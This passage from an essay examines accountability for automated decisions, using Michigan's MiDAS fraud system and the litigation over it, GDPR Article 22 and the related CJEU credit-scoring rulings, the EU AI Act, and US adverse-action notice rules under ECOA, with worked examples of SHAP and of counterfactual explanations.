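The plaintiffs in the third case, *Cahoo v. SAS*, sued individual officials and the companies that had helped to build MiDAS. FAST Enterprises had configured nearly all of the system. CSG Government Solutions had advised the agency, recommended income spreading and managed the project. FAST argued that it could not be liable because MiDAS was not a "person" under the civil rights law. A federal appeals court had already answered a similar argument in 2019, observing that "MiDAS did not create itself". In 2021, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan let the claims against both companies continue. The companies settled in January 2024, according to *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024).

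The officials paid nothing, and by 2023 only two remained in the case: Sharon Moffett-Massey, who had run the agency from 2014, and Stephen Geskey, who had led its policy unit. The appeals court gave both immunity in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw). It had said in 2019 that any reasonable official would know not to cut off benefits without notice and a hearing. But the four remaining claimants had already stopped receiving benefits when MiDAS accused them, and the state took their money months or years after sending notices. No earlier case clearly prohibited that, so the court granted immunity without deciding whether it had been lawful. Ferguson (2023) reports in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* that the judges were divided and sharply criticised the state's use of the system.

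| Party | Its part in MiDAS | What it paid or lost |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | Wrote the rules, approved the forms, collected the money | Refunds of more than $20.8 million and a $20 million settlement |
| FAST and CSG | Built the system; advised on it and managed the project | A settlement |
| Moffett-Massey and Geskey | Oversaw the agency; led its policy unit | No damages |
| Head of the overpayment collection unit | Could not stop a collection | No damages; the judge dismissed the claim |
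| Claimants | Could answer a form, if they saw it | Wages, tax refunds, homes and credit, with some of the money returned later |

This table does not show Matthias's gap. Anyone who read the logic trees could have predicted that an unanswered questionnaire would produce a finding of fraud, because the agency had written that rule. Geskey testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody had acted on his advice. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told Moffett-Massey that an automated system could not make fraud determinations. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations, although the agency had switched off the automatic findings the month before.

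Claimants met a series of people who could each shift responsibility to someone else. FAST said it had followed the agency's instructions, and CSG said it had only given advice. The collection unit did not examine whether a debt was valid, and it told people who called to dispute one to hang up and call another number. Although every part of the system was predictable, no one a claimant could reach had the power to correct it.

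Elish's idea fits better, with an important change. The claimants were blamed first, because the agency treated their failure to answer a form as proof of dishonesty. Junior staff, who were nearest to the system, seem to have escaped most of the blame. When claimants sued, the defendants pointed out that the claimants had not updated their addresses or read their emails. Some of this was true, and Cahoo could have avoided part of her trouble, but she had no control over how the software treated a missing response.

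Staff could still become the crumple zone under a stricter law. If courts accept an automated decision whenever an employee has signed it, a company has a reason to hire someone to sign. When a dismissal turns out to be wrong, the company can then blame that employee, who may have had two minutes to review the case and no access to the driver. The Amsterdam court made this harder by asking what the reviewers had done.

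### Gaps that institutions choose

In 2015, the philosopher Deborah Johnson responded to arguments like Matthias's by saying that human choices, not the complexity of the technology, determine whether there is a responsibility gap. People decide whether to release a machine they cannot predict, and they can decide beforehand who will be responsible for it. Britain's refund rule for bank-transfer scams, for example, assigns responsibility in advance.

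The Michigan case supports her argument. If one more justice had joined the dissent in *Bauserman*, people who had lost their homes because of the same software would have had no claim for damages against the state under its constitution. The agency could also have avoided most of the harm by handling unanswered questionnaires differently. If it had asked again or sent the case to an examiner, the same mismatches would have led to far fewer accusations.

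MiDAS is an easy case for this reply, however, because its rules were fixed and bad. A harder one would be a learning system whose owner had tested it carefully on real cases, audited it and allowed appeals, but which then failed in a way nobody had reason to expect. A refund rule would compensate the victim but would not show that anyone had behaved wrongly, and Matthias was concerned with blame as well as money. There might then be nobody to blame. An owner who uses that defence should first have to provide evidence of the tests, audits and appeals, and Michigan's agency had little such evidence.

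## The right to an explanation in European and American law

Michigan's unemployment agency accused claimants of misleading it but never explained why it thought their errors were deliberate. When such an accusation is automated in the European Union, the accused person can usually demand an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Uber drivers relied on in Amsterdam. American federal law gives people a comparable right when a lender refuses them credit.

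### When the GDPR allows a fully automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It is worded as a "right not to be subject" to such decisions, but in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read it as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

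Three exceptions allow a company to leave the decision to software, which apply if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person must be able to ask afterwards for a human to intervene, give their side of the case and contest the decision. Nobody has to approve the decision beforehand, so the GDPR permits full delegation in these cases.

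Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, lists the prevention of fraud and tax evasion among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. The recital does not authorise them itself, so a bank can use this exception only if a law does. According to the CJEU, that law must guarantee human intervention and a chance to challenge the decision.

Article 22 may not help the traveller whose bank declines their card in a restaurant. If they can pay with another card, the refusal probably does not affect them significantly enough for the article to apply. If it does, the bank could argue that automation is necessary for the contract, since no person could answer a payment request within a second. That argument is much weaker if the bank closes the traveller's account on suspicion of fraud, because that decision can usually wait until someone has looked at the evidence.

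### When a score counts as a decision

Lenders often buy the scores on which they base their decisions, so the lender and the scoring company can each refer an applicant to the other. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan from the behaviour of people with similar characteristics. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known as OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

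The CJEU ruled that producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22 because, as the German court had found, a low score led a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

This was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). Credit scoring remained legal, but SCHUFA now needed to meet one of the three exceptions. The CJEU left the German court to determine whether a national law on scoring qualified, though that court seriously doubted it did. The exception for contracts is not easy to meet either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022), a review of decisions by courts and regulators,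 concludes that credit scoring is necessary for a contract only if it relies on relevant information.

The ruling covers scores on which another company "draws strongly", but the Court did not set a percentage for this. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants clearly meets the test, but one that refuses 60 after an employee has considered each applicant's income and savings may not. The ruling might extend to the risk scores that Visa sends to card issuers, if an issuer declined nearly every payment above a certain score and the refusals had serious consequences. However, the case concerned loans, and the Court did not discuss fraud.

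### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what a company must disclose. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested, contrary to its assessment, that her credit standing was very good.

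An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The agency sent nothing more, yet the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling considered the matter closed. CK went to another court, whose expert recommended giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores the same method had produced in the six months before and after hers. This information would have let her check the calculation herself.

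The CJEU instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would make the reasons clear to her. The agency therefore did not have to hand over its algorithm, and doing so would not have satisfied the law. It also could not excuse itself by arguing that the calculation was too complex to explain. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the test as whether the explanation lets the person understand and challenge the decision.

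The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a *counterfactual explanation*. If the operator requires 60 points and CK has 52, for example, she can learn which record to check from the sentence "Without the unpaid bill from 2017, you would have had 63 points." Given a formula with 30 weights, she would have to do the arithmetic herself.

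A counterfactual also works with a black-box model, because the agency can remove the bill from the data, run the model again and report the result. Many other post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, which is one of Rudin's objections to them. But several changes might each have led to approval, and the agency chooses which to report. It could mention CK's age, which she cannot dispute, and leave out an address that is wrong.

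If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The GDPR therefore did not allow an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Under this procedure, CK might never see the weights, but somebody outside the company could check whether its explanation was true. The procedure is slow, though. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK first won in court, in a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year.

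In fraud cases, a counterfactual explanation could reveal the bank's thresholds to thieves. The GDPR lets national law restrict access to information to prevent crime. A bank could still name facts the customer can correct, such as an old address or a phone number the bank does not recognise, without revealing the thresholds.

### Why the AI Act treats loans and fraud differently

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on uses of AI that it lists as high-risk, in areas such as education, employment, policing and essential services. Developers of these systems must manage risks, document how they work, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The list includes software that assesses a person's creditworthiness but leaves out software that detects financial fraud.

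Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of most high-risk decisions that seriously affect them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when an employee makes the final decision using the software's output. The exception for fraud detection removes this right as well.

The preamble to the AI Act clearly explains why the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk. A score can determine whether someone gets a loan, housing, electricity or a telephone. The preamble gives a much weaker reason for leaving out fraud detection, stating only that systems provided for by EU law should not count as high-risk. A stronger defence would be that banks have to update fraud models quickly as thieves change their methods, and that more paperwork for each update would help the thieves.

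Recommendations published in March 2025 on the same consumer law blog as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) would extend the Act to all financial services and make providers of AI services liable for the damage their systems cause. The exception for fraud detection is hardest to defend when a lender's software rejects a loan application as suspected fraud. The applicant is refused a loan, just as someone with a low credit score would be, but gets none of the Act's high-risk protections. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply either if an analyst has properly reviewed the case.

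The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

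### Looser versions of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission separately proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which a company may automate a decision. The exceptions would stay much the same, but under the new wording automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. Currently, a customer can argue that a bank with plenty of loan officers doesn't need to leave the decision to software, and the proposal would make that argument much harder to win.

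Britain has already replaced the article. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies no longer need one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions, although strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Companies must still tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention. The Act treats a decision as fully automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so British courts may still have to examine what a reviewer did, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber.

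### What an American lender must disclose

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender that refuses credit, closes an account or makes its terms worse to give the customer specific reasons, whether a clerk or a neural network made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant, so it can decide in a second and explain the decision weeks later. The requirement does not cover ordinary refusals at a shop till, which means an American bank does not owe the traveller in the restaurant a notice under this law.

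The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, applied these rules to black-box models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The lender must give the principal reasons for its decision, which must be factors it actually considered. It cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, or tick the closest reason on a sample form. It need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, but it must disclose the factor even if the connection with repayment seems obscure. The official commentary on the regulation gives "age of automobile" as an example.

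The circular concluded that a lender may not use a complex model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. According to a footnote, post-hoc explanations are approximations, and lenders must be able to validate them. On this reading, American law comes close to Rudin's position, since a lender may use a black box only if it can find out which factors led to each refusal.

The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, together with a later circular on sample forms, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The law firm Morgan Lewis still listed both as withdrawn when it updated its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* in April 2026. The notice gave general reasons for withdrawing nearly 70 documents, including lighter burdens on companies and less enforcement. It did not identify any legal error in the 2022 circular, and described the withdrawals as "not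 necessarily final".

The duty to give reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, so it survives the withdrawal, and applicants can still sue. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, marks the CFPB's circular as withdrawn but refers readers to its own paper on the "continued vitality" of such guidance. In practice, applicants have lost a regulator that was likely to act on their complaints. A lender could also now argue in court that an approximate explanation is accurate enough, without having to answer the circular's warning against it.

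### How a lender chooses the reasons

With a scorecard, the lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed or the average among all applicants. The commentary on Regulation B accepts both comparisons and allows other methods with similar results. The lender then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. The commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

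In this invented example, the pass mark is 200 points and the applicant has 180.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Shortfall against those who just passed | Shortfall against all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 40 | 18 | 26 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 30 | 12 | 34 |
| Recent applications for credit | 25 | 10 | 13 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 7 | 15 |
| Time in current job | 50 | None | None |

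The main reason is late payments under the first method and the share of credit limits in use under the second. If the lender reports three reasons, only the first method's list includes recent applications, and only the second's includes the length of the applicant's credit history. Both lists are accurate, but they would lead the applicant to check and change different things.

If the lender used an outside credit score, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it. The limit rises to five if one factor is the number of recent credit enquiries. These factors explain the score and do not replace the lender's own reasons for refusing.

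A black-box model has no points to compare, so the lender has to estimate how much each factor contributed. SHAP, one of the methods in the fraud analysts' experiments, adds the factors one at a time and averages each factor's effect over every possible order. Suppose a model estimates a 5% risk of default for people with a long credit history and low card balances. The estimate rises to 8% if only the history is short or only the balances are high, and to 20% if both are true.

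For an applicant with both problems, each factor raises the risk by 3 percentage points if it is added first and by 12 if it is added second. SHAP averages the two and assigns 7.5 points to each factor, so a notice would list them as equally important. But if the lender approves anyone with a risk below 10%, the applicant could qualify by paying off the card balances alone. The applicant could learn this from a counterfactual, but not from the two listed reasons.

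### A notice for one refused applicant

The lender in the scorecard example might send this notice, using the first method:

> November 3, 2026
>
> Dear Ms Alvarez,
>
> We have refused your application of October 12 for a personal loan of $6,000. Our main reasons were:
>
> 1. You made a credit card payment more than 30 days late in June 2026.
> 2. You are using 78% of your available credit.
> 3. You have applied for credit five times in the past six months.
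>
> We used a report from Example Credit Bureau. The bureau did not make this decision and cannot explain it. You have 60 days to ask the bureau for a free copy of your report, and you may dispute anything in it that is inaccurate or incomplete.
>
> Federal law prohibits lenders from discriminating against applicants on grounds such as race, religion, sex, marital status or age.

A complete notice would add the bureau's contact details, the agency that supervises the lender, the full wording on discrimination and any credit score the lender must disclose.

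If Ms Alvarez paid on time, she can easily contest the first reason because the notice gives the month and the type of account. A shorter reason such as "late payments" might satisfy Regulation B, but she would then have to search all her accounts for the mistake. If the bureau corrects its record and a clean payment history is worth 70 points instead of 40, she would have 210 points and pass.

The applicant can do little about an accurate record that the lender treats unfairly. She may have applied five times to compare interest rates, but the lender does not have to explain why applications count against her. The notice does not show whether the lender approved other people with the same record, and ECOA does not entitle her to have a person reconsider the decision. An added sentence of the kind the CJEU suggested, such as "Without the late payment, we would have approved your application,"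 would tell her which of the three reasons to dispute first.

An applicant's rights also depend on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) makes this point about rental histories, which a lender can obtain in more than one way. Applicants are unlikely to know that the source matters when they open the letter.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado's amended AI law will also require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show them all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the rules also cover those two activities. A full list of data could reveal an error that the lender's three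 main reasons left out. But a list of 300 entries that doesn't show which ones mattered could be as hard to use as CK's formula.

### Accountability without an explanation

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and six colleagues propose that a decision-maker should prove *procedural regularity*, meaning that it fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. They argue that publishing code is neither necessary nor sufficient to hold a decision-maker to account.

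The lender would first publish a *commitment*, a short code computed from its model and a secret random number. The code reveals nothing about the model, but the lender cannot later produce a different model that matches it. When the lender refuses Ms Alvarez, it sends her a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets her verify that the model behind the published code produces a refusal when applied to her data. She learns nothing else about how the model works. If she sues, the lender can show the model to the judge, who can check that it matches the code.

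Such a proof would expose a lender that used an easier rule for a director's cousin, or that changed its model after a complaint and denied it. It can also work for a black-box model, although producing it takes far more computing than running the model. A bank could decline a card payment at once and produce the proof later.

But proving that a rule was applied consistently does not show that the rule is good. MiDAS treated unanswered questionnaires as evidence of fraud, and Michigan could have proved that it did so consistently. The proof would also not reveal that the unpaid bill in someone's file belonged to a stranger with the same name, because it covers only the calculation, not the accuracy of the data. Kroll and colleagues discuss building further requirements into the software, such as limits on discrimination, but somebody has to decide what to require.

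Logs can help reconstruct a decision if they record the data, the version of the model, and any reviewer's actions and their timing. In Michigan, the log showed that steps attributed to an examiner had been automatic. A log cannot show whether the rule was fair, and a company that keeps its own log can alter it later unless it publishes a cryptographic commitment to each entry as the entry is made.

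Outcome audits, such as comparing mistaken refusals by district, also work on a black box, but they need many cases. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 5% of creditworthy applicants in one district and 4% in another. With 200 creditworthy applicants in each district, that is ten mistakes against eight, which could easily be chance. With 20,000 in each, it is 1,000 against 800, which is almost certainly not chance. The lender also rarely learns which refusals were mistakes, as with declined card payments.

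In the United States, an audit that finds a disparity now has less legal force. Regulation B used to recognise an *effects test*, under which a neutral rule could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group disproportionately. The CFPB removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026, as the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains. A neutral factor now breaches the regulation only if it stands in for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging people, which an audit of outcomes can seldom prove.

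The change took effect on 21 July 2026. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* welcomes it and notes that state laws have not changed and that claims based on effects remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers loans secured on homes. The gap is therefore widest for credit cards, car loans and personal loans like the one Ms Alvarez wanted. In November 2026, according to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, so the problem that the effects test addressed remains.

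An appeal can correct individual mistakes that an audit would miss. Some appeals work without an explanation. A cardholder can say whether she made a payment without knowing anything about the fraud model, and British banks refund most scam victims without establishing why their software let the payment through. But a refused borrower cannot tell which of a hundred facts to correct unless the lender names it.

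Appeals also depend on people coming forward. If the same data error leads a lender to refuse 1,000 applicants and 20 of them appeal, correcting those 20 decisions leaves 980 people without a loan. A lender with good logs could find the others and score them again.
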